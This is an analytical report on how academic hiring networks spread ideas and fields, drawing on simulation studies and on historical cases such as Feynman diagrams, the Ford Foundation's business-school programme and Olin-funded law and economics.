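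The formula can also require a p above 1, which is impossible for a probability, even for ideas that start well above the bottom of the hierarchy. If an idea from the top decile has p = 0.05, one from the ninth decile would need p = 1.09 to match it. An idea from the fifth decile can match one from the top decile only if the top-decile idea has a p of about 0.15 or less. Above that, the shortfall may not matter much, because the curves flatten once an idea reaches most of the network.

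The 6.6 is a ratio of probabilities, fitted to one hiring network in a simulation where hiring is nearly the only way ideas spread, so it doesn't measure how much better an idea has to be. The formula is useful mainly because it shows that the penalty grows with every step down in prestige.

### Whether the origin affects the reception

The simulation gives an idea the same p wherever it starts. In practice, people may take an idea more seriously when it comes from a famous department, as Merton argued about famous scientists. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that their results may be a lower bound on the real advantage of starting in a famous department.

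Two studies suggest that other aspects of an idea's origin also affect its spread. *Marginalized and Overlooked?* (Cheng and Weinberg, 2025) found that biomedical researchers take up important new ideas from women less often than those from men. This is partly because women have fewer connections, but even researchers close to the originator in the network were less likely to use a woman's idea. *The increasing fragmentation of global science limits the diffusion of ideas* (2024) compared 9,635 pairs of countries. The odds that an idea would spread between two countries were 1.5 times the baseline when one country's scientists gave the other's work unusually high recognition, and 0.8 times the baseline when recognition was unusually low. Neither study measured university prestige, and recognition between countries may partly reflect the quality of the work.

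An idea's reception also depends on the idea itself and on the field it enters. Cheng, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *How new ideas diffuse in science*, followed nearly 60,000 new ideas through 38 million publications and found that ideas spread more widely when authors used them consistently and when the ideas fitted existing research. A mediocre idea that is easy to use could therefore have a higher p than a brilliant one that requires years of study, so "quality" is a poor name for p.

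Departments also change the people they hire. Danús, Davis and colleagues followed researchers who received job offers from three American chemical engineering departments (*Gender and the influence of research environment in topic selection*, 2024). At the time of the offer, those who accepted and those who declined were about equally close to the department's topics. Afterwards, 60% of those who accepted moved closer to those topics, compared with 32% of those who declined, even when papers written with the new colleagues were excluded. A newcomer who is the only person in a department working on an unusual topic may therefore drop it, a possibility the simulation excludes.

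Prestigious departments could spread a new topic furthest, but they may be especially slow to hire people who work on it. *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines* (2025) finds that professors at top-ranked universities tend to keep to one discipline, and suggests that this is one reason those universities hire fewer highly interdisciplinary candidates. This may affect many new fields, because they draw on several disciplines.

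### Coauthors as another channel

The simulation also uses faculty hiring to represent nearly all contact between departments. The researchers argue that other channels probably follow prestige too, so including them might reduce the top departments' advantage only slightly.

Barnes and colleagues provide the best test of that argument in *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities*. They linked 5,348 computer science professors by coauthorship and calculated each professor's closeness, which is 1 divided by the average number of coauthorship links it takes to reach everyone else. Professors at prestigious departments were much closer to the rest of the field. They report an R² of −0.81 for this relationship, but a fitted line can't have a negative R², so the figure is presumably the correlation.

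Coauthorship therefore favours the same departments as hiring, but a coauthorship link can carry ideas in both directions, while a hiring arrow carries them in only one. In the five-university example, an idea from E reaches no other department through hiring, even with p = 1. If a professor at E had a coauthor at A, and that link also passed ideas on with p = 1, the idea would reach all five departments.

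Scientists seem to draw their coauthors into new topics. *Impactful scientists have higher tendency to involve collaborators in new topics* (2022) found that when a scientist starts on a new topic, each existing collaborator has about an 11% chance of joining in. *Collaboration and topic switches in science* (Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) studied twenty topics in physics, computer science, and biology and medicine, and found that people with even one coauthor active in a topic were far more likely to take it up than people with none. Highly productive coauthors had more influence.

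In most of the twenty topics, several active coauthors had a larger combined effect than they would have had if each acted independently. The hiring simulation gives each arrow an independent chance, so it may underestimate how often a topic reaches a department with several contacts who work on it. Venturini and colleagues caution that people with many coauthors in a topic may have been likely to take it up anyway.

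#### Adding one coauthor

Barnes and colleagues also simulated a fellowship to help professors and students on the edge of the network. It would pay for someone at a lower-ranked university to spend a semester with a research group at a top-ranked one and write a paper with them. The simulation represented each fellowship as a single link between the fellow and a randomly chosen professor at a top department. They applied it to people from racial minorities, who tended to be less central. Every fellow moved closer to the rest of the field, and those at the lowest-ranked universities gained the most.

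To estimate the effect on jobs, they studied 2,041 professors who began publishing in 2010 or later. They identified each professor's coauthors from their first few years of publishing, then used closeness and the rank of the doctoral university to predict the rank of the current employer. Doctoral rank mattered more than twice as much as closeness. Adding the extra link for students from the lowest-ranked universities (86th to 155th) raised their employer's predicted rank by 4.4 places.

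This gain is small and may not be real. The prediction assumes that closeness causes better jobs, and the researchers say that only running a programme could show whether it does. On the other hand, a real visit would usually produce several new coauthors rather than one. Even a successful programme would create no new posts, so it would mostly change who gets the good jobs.

The fellowship looks more promising for spreading ideas than one would expect from the 4.4 places, because it would give a department that places few graduates a direct link to one that places many. Barnes and colleagues did not simulate the spread of ideas, so this remains untested.

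### Feynman diagrams

The history of Feynman diagrams shows how hiring can spread a technique that is hard to learn from print. Richard Feynman introduced the diagrams in spring 1948 to organise long calculations in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact. *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* (Kaiser, 2005) recounts that his audience of leading theorists could not follow him, and that even close colleagues needed repeated coaching.

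That autumn Freeman Dyson, who had spent months talking with Feynman, moved to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He joined eleven other young theorists there, mostly on two-year postdoctoral posts. Their new building was not ready, so they shared one office for much of the autumn, and Dyson taught them the diagrams and organised joint calculations there. They then left for teaching jobs around the country and trained their own students.

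Between 1949 and 1954, these postdocs and the people they trained submitted more than 80% of the articles that used the diagrams in the Physical Review, the main American physics journal. Over 80% of the authors were still students or postdocs when they started using the diagrams. Few established professors took them up. Older physicists, Kaiser writes, "simply did not 're-tool'". In the computer science data, topics more often reached a department through professors who already worked there.

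Dyson had published step-by-step instructions, but these were rarely enough to learn the method from. At the University of Pennsylvania, one of the former Princeton postdocs had to advise a student to change his dissertation topic or leave graduate school, because nobody there could teach him the method. The computer science topics were probably easier to learn alone, which may be why so many professors took them up. A founder could therefore ask how long a competent outsider needs to learn the new subject without a teacher, since a subject that takes longer to learn will depend more on hiring to spread.

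Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005), in *The power of a good idea*, fitted several epidemic models to the number of physicists using Feynman diagrams in the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union. The simplest model, in which a single contact can turn a physicist into a user, missed the American figures by an average of 2.8 authors per data point. A model that added a period of apprenticeship, repeated contact and a group of sceptics missed by 1.5. Extra parameters usually improve a fit, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself that the diagrams spread through personal contact. The historical record is stronger evidence, because the researchers knew of only one case in the three countries where physicists had learned the diagrams adequately from texts alone.

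In Moscow, the influential physicist Lev Landau was sceptical of Feynman diagrams and blocked discussion of them in his seminar in the early 1950s. The hiring simulation does not include people like Landau, who can keep a department from adopting an idea however many contacts the department has.

A faculty hiring network would also omit the Institute, where the diagrams took off, and would show the Princeton postdocs as graduates of their doctoral universities. The 81% figure for computer science has the same weakness, because it counts the doctoral university as the source of the topic even when the newcomer learned it as a postdoc elsewhere. Anyone tracing a new subject should record postdoctoral posts as well as doctorates.

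## Projecting future hiring from today's network

Anyone choosing where to start a research field would want to know whether today's leading universities will still lead in thirty years and how many professors a founding group is likely to train. Simulations of hiring help answer the first question, and a count of each department's graduates and staff gives a rough projection for the second.

### Simulating retirements and hires

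Lee and colleagues simulated hiring in business, computer science and history, the three disciplines with hand-collected rosters. Each step of the simulation fills one post:

1. A randomly chosen professor retires.
2. The department chooses the university that its next professor will come from, using a fixed rule that favours prestige. With probability p, it ignores the rule and chooses a university at random.
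3. The program updates the network, and another professor retires.

The researchers compared five rules.

| Rule | What raises a university's chance of placing a graduate |
|---|---|
| Production | Having many graduates who are professors anywhere |
| Local preference | Having many graduates in the hiring department |
| Rank | A high position in the SpringRank hierarchy |
| Production and rank | The first and third combined |
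| Local preference and rank | The second and third combined |

The parameter β sets how strongly departments favour prestige. Under the production rule, a university with twice as many graduates in the network as another is twice as likely to place the next one if β = 1, and four times as likely if β = 2.

Each simulation started in one of two ways. In the equal start, the program drew every professor's doctoral university at random. In the unequal start, each university had its real number of graduates, placed at random among the departments. Lee and colleagues then checked whether the network ended up with a realistic Gini coefficient and share of upward hires.

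Simulated networks in which more than half of the hires ignored prestige never resembled the real ones. The rule that makes a university's chance of placing a graduate proportional to its rank also failed, apart from one borderline setting in business, because it spreads hires too evenly. Under that rule, the top university places only about twice as many graduates as the average one, so the top 18 of 205 departments would train 17% of professors, whereas 18 computer science departments have trained half.

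Local preference worked only from the unequal start. If every department begins with a random mix of staff and then keeps hiring from the universities it has hired from before, departments probably come to favour different universities, so no university leads everywhere.

The researchers' test for a realistic network was loose. Under the formula as printed, a network could pass with its share of upward hires wrong by 30 percentage points, or by ten if the formula is missing a square root. Comparisons on features they had not used to tune the simulations are more informative. The production rule best matched how central universities of each rank are in the network. Local preference better matched how heavily departments of different ranks rely on the top tenth of universities. Its correlation with the real pattern was 0.70 to 0.81, depending on the discipline, against 0.30 to 0.50 for production.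 Lee and colleagues conclude that real departments respond both to a university's overall record and to their own history of hiring from it.

*Global and local preferential attachment in faculty hiring*, a March 2026 conference talk by Smith and Lynn, combines these two mechanisms in a model with one parameter for each. The model reproduces how unevenly universities place graduates and how unevenly professors flow between pairs of universities. Neither pattern involves a ranking, so reproducing them does not show that the model would produce a realistic hierarchy or realistic changes in rank.

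The production rule probably isn't the whole explanation. It gives a university the same chance of filling an opening at any department, so it produces much the same network as the null model that shuffles hires while keeping each university's totals. The blog post *hierarchies in faculty hiring networks* (2015) quotes the original study of these three disciplines, which found that the real hierarchies were 19–33% stronger than unequal production would explain.

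### Why an equal start can become steep

Suppose ten universities have each trained ten of a field's 100 professors, and one then reaches twelve by chance. Under the production rule with β = 1, it can now expect 12% of future hires instead of 10%, so it has no tendency to return to ten. Chance may next take it up to fifteen or down to eight. Over many hires, the universities' numbers of professors drift far apart, even though their graduates are equally good.

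Random hires make universities more equal, so a realistic network can contain only a few of them. With β = 1, the best match to the data had 0.7% random hires in business, 0.9% in history and 2% in computer science.

This drift is slow. When random hires were this rare, Lee and colleagues ran their simulations for 800n² hires, where n is the number of universities. For 112 business schools, that is about ten million hires, or more than a thousand for every post. The networks may have settled well before the end, but the result does not show that an equal system would develop a steep hierarchy within a century.

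Kawakatsu, Chodrow and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of Hierarchy in Networked Endorsement Dynamics*, asked how strong the preference for prestige has to be before equality breaks down. In their model, a university's score depends on its past placements, which count for less as they age. Department i hires from university j with a probability proportional to e^u, where

u = β₁sⱼ + β₂(sᵢ − sⱼ)²

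Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the two scores, and β₁ is the preference for prestige. A negative β₂ means departments tend to hire from universities near their own level. In a nearly equal system, small leads fade if β₁ is below a critical value and grow into a hierarchy if it is above. The preference for similar universities affects the shape of the hierarchy but not the critical value.

Kawakatsu and colleagues fitted the model to 6,019 placements from a genealogy of mathematicians. They used the 70 universities that placed the most graduates between 1960 and 2000, and inferred a hire whenever a graduate of one university supervised a doctorate at another. A count of remembered placements predicted new ones better than PageRank or SpringRank, which also depend on where the graduates went. This supports the production rule.

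Their estimate of β₁ was 1.28, slightly below the critical value of 1.36. At 1.28, the model can sustain either equality or an existing hierarchy, depending on where it starts. If mathematics started again with equal universities, they might therefore stay fairly equal, whereas in Lee and colleagues' simulations a steep hierarchy eventually forms from an equal start. The estimate is too close to the critical value to settle the disagreement, especially since the formula for that value assumes a much longer memory than the data suggest. But both models imply that an existing hierarchy tends to last.

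In the fitted model, a placement's weight halves about every five years. In Lee and colleagues' simulation, a graduate counts fully until retirement. If placements do fade this quickly, a department that starts placing students well could gain standing within a decade. Old placements would still matter indirectly, because they influenced later hires.

### How far the ranking moves

To see how much universities move by chance, Lee and colleagues simulated hiring under the production rule with β = 1. They let the networks settle, then made as many further hires as there were professors.

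| | Business | Computer science | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the final top fifth that had risen into it | 7% | 12% | 8% |
| Share of the final middle fifth that had come from another fifth | 20–30% | 29–49% | 23–52% |

In business, only 20% of schools moved to a different fifth, and nearly all of those moved to a neighbouring one. In computer science, the 12% is about five of the 41 departments in the top fifth.

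The top ranks are more stable because luck changes a large producer's total by a smaller percentage. Under the production rule, a department with 140 graduates in the network would typically gain or lose about 17 (12%) during this experiment. A department with 13 would typically gain or lose five (almost 40%), so it can easily change places with the many other departments that have similar totals.

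If retirements are random, as in the rest of the simulation, some posts change hands several times and about 37% never do, although Lee and colleagues describe the experiment as replacing roughly every professor once. Replacing every professor would take more hires and produce somewhat more movement.

Morgan and colleagues compared censuses of computer science professors from 2011 and 2017 and found 1,076 people in the second who were not in the first, or about 180 a year. At that rate, the field would take about 27 years to hire as many professors as it had in 2011.

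The same censuses show how unrealistic it can be to assume that a field stays the same size. Only 478 professors had left since 2011, so more than half of the newcomers filled additional posts. Lee and colleagues' simulation adds no posts, and its departments cannot open, grow or close. Every department also follows the same hiring rule, regardless of who applies.

Candidates have no choice in the simulation either. Real candidates can turn down offers, and if they turn down less prestigious departments more often, leading departments should find it easier to stay ahead. But a university that spends heavily to improve may rise much faster than it would by luck. The simulation therefore shows how little the ranking would change if nobody tried to change it. A founder can reasonably expect most leading universities to keep their position for a few decades, but can't count on a department in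 the middle of the ranking to keep its exact place.

### The replacement ratio

A department's replacement ratio is the number of professors it has trained divided by the number it employs.

In a closed system, where every professor trained at one of its departments, the ratio for the whole system is 1, because each professor counts once as a graduate and once as an employee. The plain average of the departments' ratios can be far from 1. In the five-university example from the section on rankings, A has trained twelve professors and employs one, so its ratio is 12. B's is 1.6, C's 0.67, D's 0.14 and E's 0. The five ratios average 2.9, but weighting each by the number of professors the university employs gives an average of 1.

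Real fields also hire people who trained outside their own departments. On the computer science roster, 87% of professors trained at one of the departments on it, so the ratio for the whole group is 0.87.

A current ratio describes past hiring. To forecast from it how many professors today's staff will train, we have to assume that the number of posts stays constant and that the department keeps placing students as well as it has. A department that has recently expanded will look worse than it is, because its new professors have not had time to train anyone.

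The ratio also leaves out students who do other work. *A Better Understanding of the Faculty Educating Computer Science Students* (Wills, 2024) counted 3,880 American doctorates in computer and information sciences over two academic years ending in 2022. That is about eleven doctorates for each of the roughly 180 newcomers a year in the earlier censuses. The periods and countries don't match exactly, but most doctoral students clearly cannot become professors at these departments.

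#### Ratios from real data

Eighteen departments trained half of the 5,032 computer science professors, an average of about 140 each. Universities outside the roster trained another 644, so the other 187 departments trained about ten each. If Clauset's half includes only professors who trained within the roster, the averages are about 122 and 12.

These totals need to be corrected for department size, because leading departments tend to be larger. The table shows the correction applied to the totals of 140 and 10 for three assumed sizes.

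| Assumed staff in each of the 18 | Ratio for the 18 | Ratio for the other 187 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 (about average) | 5.6 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 0.45 |
| 75 | 1.9 | 0.51 |

Even if the 18 departments were three times the average size, they would have trained nearly two professors for each one they employ, while other departments would have trained about one for every two they employ.

For Canadian mechanical engineering, the ratio of professors trained to professors employed requires no assumption about size. In Lievers and colleagues' data, Toronto and McGill had together trained about 154 of the country's professors and employed 90, a ratio of 1.7. The ratio within Canada would be meaningless for MIT, which employs none of these professors.

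Anyone can calculate the ratio for a single computer science department from the file on Netzschleuder by dividing the number of arrows that leave the department by the number that arrive. Self-hires belong in both counts. A user should delete the "All others" node before ranking universities but has to keep it for this calculation, because the professors it represents are on the department's staff.

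For the newer national file, the user has to add up the "total" column, which Tiago Peixoto describes in the catalogue entry. Wapman and colleagues' online ranking cannot replace this step, because a production rank does not show how many professors a university trained or employs.

A high prestige rank does not guarantee many placements. The comments on *hierarchies in faculty hiring networks* quote the original study's example of Caltech, which ranked above 98.5% of other universities in computer science although 27 lower-ranked ones had placed more professors. Caltech could rank high with few placements because those graduates went to prestigious departments. The ranking method puts departments with no placements at the bottom, since every professor they hired would otherwise count as an upward hire. One commenter mistakenly blames the method for Caltech's rank, claiming that it puts such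 departments at the top.

Whole fields also have replacement ratios. Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore, in *Interdisciplinary Faculty Hiring*, linked the doctoral and hiring departments of 107,039 American professors. Their figures imply that comparative literature has trained about 230 professors, many of whom teach in other fields, for every 100 it employs. Computational biology has trained 39 per 100, and international affairs 25. A low ratio is normal for a young field and not a sign that it is failing, because its first professors had to train in other fields.

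### Ten founders

These numbers are invented to show how the projection works. Ten founders in departments with a replacement ratio of 3 train 30 professors over their careers. If those 30 work where the ratio is 0.8, they train 24 more. Ten founders in departments with a ratio of 0.5 train five professors, who train four more if they also work where the ratio is 0.8.

Using 0.8 for both groups probably understates the difference, because graduates of leading departments are more likely to get jobs in leading departments. Suppose a closed field has 100 professors. Leading departments employ 20 of them and have a ratio of 3, so they trained 60. The other departments employ 80 and have a ratio of 0.5, so they trained 40. Of the 20 professors in leading departments, 18 trained in a leading department and two trained elsewhere.

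In this field, 30% of the leading departments' graduates work in a leading department, compared with 5% of the other departments' graduates. The first group of founders still trains 30 professors, but nine of them now work in leading departments, where the ratio is 3, and 21 work in other departments, where it is 0.5. Those 30 professors train 37.5 more, while the second group's five graduates train only 3.1. The gap between the groups has grown from six-fold to twelve-fold.

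#### Professors and their advisors

The same invented field helps explain Wapman and colleagues' estimate that a typical American-trained professor will supervise 2.4 times fewer future professors than their advisor did. The 100 professors train an average of one future professor each. But 60 of them had advisors in leading departments, who train three each, and the other 40 had advisors who train an average of 0.5. Averaged over the 100 professors, a professor's advisor trains two, twice as many as the professor does.

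The gap arises because that average counts advisors with many successful students many times and leaves out advisors with none. It can therefore exist even if the profession stays the same size. It would be a mistake to divide a founding group's output by 2.4 in every generation, which would turn 30 professors into 12 and then five.

The census does not record advisors, so Wapman and colleagues' estimate describes differences between universities and cannot predict what a particular advisor's students will do.

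### Growth, delay and changes of topic

#### Growth

The number of computer science professors grew by about 12% between the 2011 and 2017 censuses, or 1.9% a year. If this growth continues, and professors' students start their own faculty jobs an average of 23 years after the professors did, the number of posts would grow by about half in that time. Each professor would then train about 1.5 future professors on average instead of one. A ratio of 0.8 would become 1.2, so a topic that would have slowly died out could grow instead. Continued growth is not a safe assumption, because universities may stop adding posts.

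#### Delay

Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore found that professors took an average of 5.4 years to get their first tenure-track job after their doctorate if they stayed in the same field, and 7.1 years if they moved to a different one. The second figure may be the better guide for a new subject whose graduates must look for jobs in several kinds of department. These are averages across academia, so the wait may be shorter in computer science.

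If a founder takes on a first student immediately and the doctorate takes five years, that student becomes a professor after ten to twelve years. The student's own students would become professors after another ten to twelve. If the founder keeps graduating students until year 30, the last of them becomes a professor in about year 35. The 30 professors in the illustration are therefore a total for the founders' whole careers, and there might be none after ten years.

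#### Changes of topic

The replacement ratio counts every professor a department trains, including those who drop their doctoral topic. Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore compared publications before and after the first tenure-track job for people hired outside their doctoral field. Of these people, 34.5% worked on their doctoral field's topics throughout, and 13.1% switched from those topics to the hiring field's. So more than a quarter of those who worked on their doctoral field's topics before they were hired switched afterward.

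Losses from a narrow subject could be larger. A computer scientist who moved from AI safety to another part of machine learning would not count as changing topic in this study, because both belong to the same field.

The table applies these adjustments to the invented founders in cases where posts grow by half in each generation, 30% of new professors leave the topic, or both. In every row except the last, the second generation trains where the ratio is 0.8.

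| Assumption | Ten founders at a ratio of 3: first and second generations | Ten founders at a ratio of 0.5: first and second generations |
|---|---|---|
| No growth, nobody leaves the topic | 30, then 24 | 5, then 4 |
| Growth | 45, then 54 | 7.5, then 9 |
| Some leave the topic | 21, then 12 | 3.5, then 2 |
| Growth, and some leave the topic | 32, then 26 | 5.3, then 4.4 |
| No growth, graduates of leading departments get better jobs | 30, then 37.5 | 5, then 3.1 |

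Growth and changes of topic affect both groups of founders equally here, so the first group stays six times ahead. In reality, students from leading departments might find it easier to keep working on an unusual topic, because they have more jobs to choose from.

The projection also leaves out adoption by conversion, which accounted for 63% of the adoptions in the study of five computer science topics. A founder who persuades twenty established professors to take up the subject within five years could add more people than ten founders with a ratio of 0.5 would train in their careers.

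Averages are especially unreliable for predicting one person's results. If each placement is independent of the others, a lone founder at a ratio of 0.5 has a 61% chance of never training a professor, compared with 5% at a ratio of 3. Both chances are probably higher in reality, because a few advisors train a large share of the professors.

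## Where founders of earlier fields chose to start

Founders in leading departments do better in the projections, but the projections rest on invented numbers. Several foundations have tried this strategy in practice, funding a subject at a few prominent universities and expecting others to copy it or hire the graduates.

### Status, resources and forgotten failures

*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) proposes four conditions that help a new intellectual movement emerge and become established. Two are relevant to choosing a university. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars are unhappy with the main ideas of their day, and more likely to succeed when it has access to key resources, which in academia include faculty posts.

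Both conditions concern people and resources, so they favour starting at leading universities only if those universities provide both. They often do, but a famous department can also leave a new subject to a junior professor whom senior colleagues can dismiss. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a commentary on the theory, criticises the article for discussing very few concrete mechanisms. Faculty hiring could be one such mechanism.

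Frickel and Gross illustrate their theory with failed movements as well as successful ones. Most histories leave out the failures, which can make leading universities look like better starting points than they are. If founders started 40 fields at leading universities and eight elsewhere, and a quarter of each group survived, ten of the twelve surviving fields would have begun at a leading university, even though the starting point made no difference to survival.

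One remedy is to study attempts to build a field whether or not they succeeded. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, did roughly this for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. The cases include American geriatrics and the conservative legal movement, but also cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, neither of which became an established academic discipline. Muehlhauser concluded that the obvious methods of building a field often work. That is a reason to try them, but a founder can't infer from it whether they work better at Harvard than at a university in the middle of the ranking.

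### Making the peaks higher

Wickliffe Rose ran the General Education Board, a Rockefeller charity, from 1923 to 1928. His motto was "make the peaks higher", meaning that money should go to institutions that were already strong. He also proposed a sister organisation for work abroad, which began in 1923 with funds from John D. Rockefeller Jr., according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *The International Education Board, 1923-1938*. The Center credits this board with building a major scientific network in Europe and the United States in five years.

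The policy was part of a wider shift by American foundations from helping needy colleges to investing in universities that seemed able to make an impact. *Stanford University and Foundation Funding* describes this shift, as well as "insider granting" at Stanford, whose president, Ray Lyman Wilbur, was a trustee of both the Rockefeller Foundation and the General Education Board and argued for Stanford when they discussed grants in the 1920s and 1930s. A university could therefore become a leading one partly because its president helped decide where the money went.

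This is weak evidence for anyone founding a field. Rose was strengthening science in general, so we cannot follow the spread of any single new subject. The simulations of hiring also suggest that strong universities tend to stay strong without special help, so their later success does not show what the grants added.

### Ford and the business schools

The Ford Foundation's programme in business education is much closer to what a founder of a field would do. In 1954 the foundation set out to replace practical instruction in running a company with research based on economics, statistics and psychology. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Birth of the Modern MBA* names five schools that the foundation built up as centres: Harvard, Carnegie Tech (now Carnegie Mellon), Columbia, Stanford and Chicago. These schools were to train doctoral students who would then teach at business schools across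 the country.

When Ford gave the school $2 million for five years, Harvard's director of research said that colleges expected enrolments to double or triple within ten years (Linden 1954, in The Harvard Crimson). Harvard could not grow that much, the director explained, but it could train teachers for other schools. In the terms of this report, Ford was paying to raise the replacement ratios of five departments.

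By 1965 Ford had spent $46.3 million, about $375 million in 2019 dollars. Half went to business schools, and the rest paid for fellowships, research projects, workshops and publications. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Bolsters Business Education* gives a total of $35 million over twelve years, perhaps because it counts fewer of these activities.

The five business schools Ford chose included Chicago's, which Time called "relatively little-known" when it reported a grant of $1.375 million, $1 million of it for two endowed professorships. But the university was famous, and since universities tend to rank similarly across fields, a little-known school at a leading university may be a safer choice than its own reputation suggests.

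Most of the evidence that other schools followed is testimony from people close to the programme. James Howell wrote in 1966 that Ford had been by far the strongest force behind a "revolution" in business education. But Howell had coauthored a 1959 study that Ford funded and sent to every full-time business professor in the country. Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, also says other schools emulated the elite programmes.

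A better test would count where the five schools' doctoral graduates found jobs before and after the grants. The hand-collected roster from 2012 can't replace that test. A few business schools had trained most of the professors on it, as would be expected if Ford's plan had worked, but computer science and history were even more concentrated without Ford's programme.

Even a perfect record of placements would not isolate the effect of starting at the top. Ford also ran summer seminars and short courses for professors and deans from some 600 other business programmes, so many schools could have changed through retraining instead of hiring. Enrolments were also rising so fast that these schools would have needed new teachers anyway.

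### Olin and the law schools

Law and economics uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, for example by asking which liability rule would prevent accidents at the lowest cost. According to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2014), few legal scholars in the 1960s thought economics was relevant outside specialties such as antitrust, but by 2014 every American law degree included some exposure to law and economics, in compulsory courses as well as specialist seminars.

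The John M. Olin Foundation, founded by a conservative arms manufacturer, was the main backer of law and economics. It spent more than $68 million on the field between 1977 and 2002, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Economic Logic Into Our Legal System*. It funded universities including Chicago, Harvard, Yale, Georgetown and Stanford. Stanford Law School received $8.2 million, and the school's *Law and Economics Program Receives $3 Million Gift* lists 296 working papers and 369 research grants among the results.

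According to an Urban Institute summary of research on conservative philanthropy, the Olin Foundation in the early 1980s adopted what its director, James Piereson, called the "beachhead strategy". It would place small programmes in elite universities on the theory that others would follow. Piereson later told The New York Times that law and economics had been "a way into the law schools" (quoted in Leiter Reports, *Right-Wing Olin Foundation, Major Benefactor of Law & Economics*, 2005).

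#### The Yale fellows

The Olin Foundation considered its student fellowships at Yale a great success. In a 2000 memo, it noted that 61 former fellows were professors at American law schools. The political scientist Steven Teles, who quotes the memo in a history of the conservative legal movement, suspects that some of these fellows would have succeeded anyway.

A former fellow, writing on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, thinks this is an understatement. Yale gave financial aid based only on need, so Olin's money replaced aid that the law school would otherwise have paid. The writer could recall no special duties or training for fellows, only an annual invitation to a reception. But hiring committees could tell from the fellowship that a candidate was interested in the subject, and Olin also paid for faculty work and summer research.

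The 61 professors are therefore good evidence of where Yale's graduates went, but they are poor evidence of the fellowships' effect. To measure that effect, Olin would have had to compare fellows with similar Yale students who had no fellowship. Anyone who funds doctoral students at a leading university will face the same problem, because many of those students would have had good careers without the funding.

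#### Whether other schools followed

Harvard provides some direct evidence of imitation. *New Program Ties Ec and Law*, a report on the law school's new programme, quotes its director, Steven Shavell, as saying that existing programmes at Yale, Stanford and Chicago were one factor in Harvard's decision. But Harvard had offered courses in the subject for years, and the Olin Foundation was paying $900,000 for the new programme. Harvard is also a leading school, so its example is weak evidence that less prestigious schools will follow without the foundation's money.

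Many schools eventually taught the subject, but it is hard to say how much of that Olin caused. Reason's *A New Study Utterly Fails to Demonstrate the Sinister Effects* makes this objection to the review that the Urban Institute summarises, arguing that the review mainly lists the achievements of scholars who had received conservative money. Reason is a libertarian magazine with an interest in playing down the influence of such donors, but the objection is sound. The foundation's admirers make the same mistake when they credit it with everything its grantees achieved.

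Olin also spent more than $500,000 on each of its programmes at two prominent law schools, Duke and the University of Pennsylvania, then ended both because they had too little impact. Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who writes Leiter Reports, comments that Duke had been especially weak in economic analysis of law and that the foundation seemed "beguiled by the institutional aura". Leiter is openly hostile to Olin and doesn't explain the failure at Pennsylvania. Still, the Duke case is a good reason to check whether anyone at a highly ranked university can lead the work before choosing it.

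Success also had drawbacks for Olin, which had little control over how elite schools used its money. As the subject became mainstream, it attracted more moderate liberals and became more mathematical. A founder who wants a field to keep a particular purpose should expect leading departments to change the field as they adopt it.

### One founder at several universities

Henry Manne, a law professor, tried to build law and economics at several universities. His attempts allow a better comparison than the famous programmes do, because the founder and the subject stayed the same while the university changed. The table combines the Urban Institute's account with Teles's, which The Volokh Conspiracy summarises.

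| University | Outside money | Support from the administration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rochester, late 1960s | Too little | Yes | Manne's project collapsed |
| Emory, early 1980s | Yes, from Olin | Too little | Manne's centre failed |
| George Mason, later | Yes | Yes, with unusual powers as dean | Manne rebuilt the law school around the subject |

George Mason hired Manne because it wanted a stronger law school, so it was not at the top of the hierarchy. Farrell (2009), in *Fabians and Gramscians in law and economics*, contrasts Manne's approach of taking over a whole school with Olin's approach of adding programmes to schools that other people ran.

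Three attempts over some twenty years are weak evidence, especially since Manne had more experience by the third and law and economics had become more respectable. But they suggest that money and a willing administration are both necessary, and that a high rank is not. They don't show whether a field can spread from a school without a high rank, because rebuilding one law school is different from training professors whom other law schools hire.

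Manne also reached the courts without going through faculty hiring. Olin's first grant for law and economics, $100,000 in 1974, went to Manne's centre at the University of Miami, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Linking Law and Economics*. The centre's seminars introduced judges to economics. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) found in *Ideas Have Consequences* that Manne's course trained almost half of all federal judges between 1976 and 1999.

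They compared each judge's rulings before and after the course. Afterwards, judges used more economic language, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and imposed more and longer prison sentences. The course admitted judges on a first-come, first-served basis and attracted them from all backgrounds, so it is unlikely that only sympathetic judges attended. This is stronger causal evidence than any we have on the elite law schools. A founder who wants to change what practitioners do may be able to do so by teaching them directly, without any faculty appointments.

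### A field that failed at Yale

In 1969 the US Agency for International Development gave Yale Law School $1 million, close to $8 million in 2021 money, to study how law could help poorer countries modernise. Abel and Trubek (2021), in *The Short Happy Life of the Yale Program in Law and Modernization*, recall that the proposal was seven pages long and gave Yale almost complete freedom to design the programme. They ran the programme with William Felstiner, an associate dean.

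The programme had nearly everything a founder could want from a leading university. In 1972–73 it supported three Yale professors, two visiting professors and eight research fellows. Its directors told the agency that they intended to create a new field, train a small group of advanced researchers and help similar centres grow elsewhere.

But neither Abel nor Trubek had tenure. The programme attracted students who were critical of American law and foreign policy while protests were disrupting the campus, and some senior professors came to see the two directors as allies of the radicals. Both had left by 1975. Their successors returned the programme to conventional training for graduate law students, and it had closed by 1977.

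The wider field of law and development collapsed at about the same time, so Yale's internal politics do not fully explain the end of its programme. *Law in Development* (Chibundu, 1997) says the field flourished for barely a decade and declined when the Ford Foundation and other private funders withdrew. A more secure programme at Yale might have lasted longer, but fewer departments would have been left to hire its graduates.

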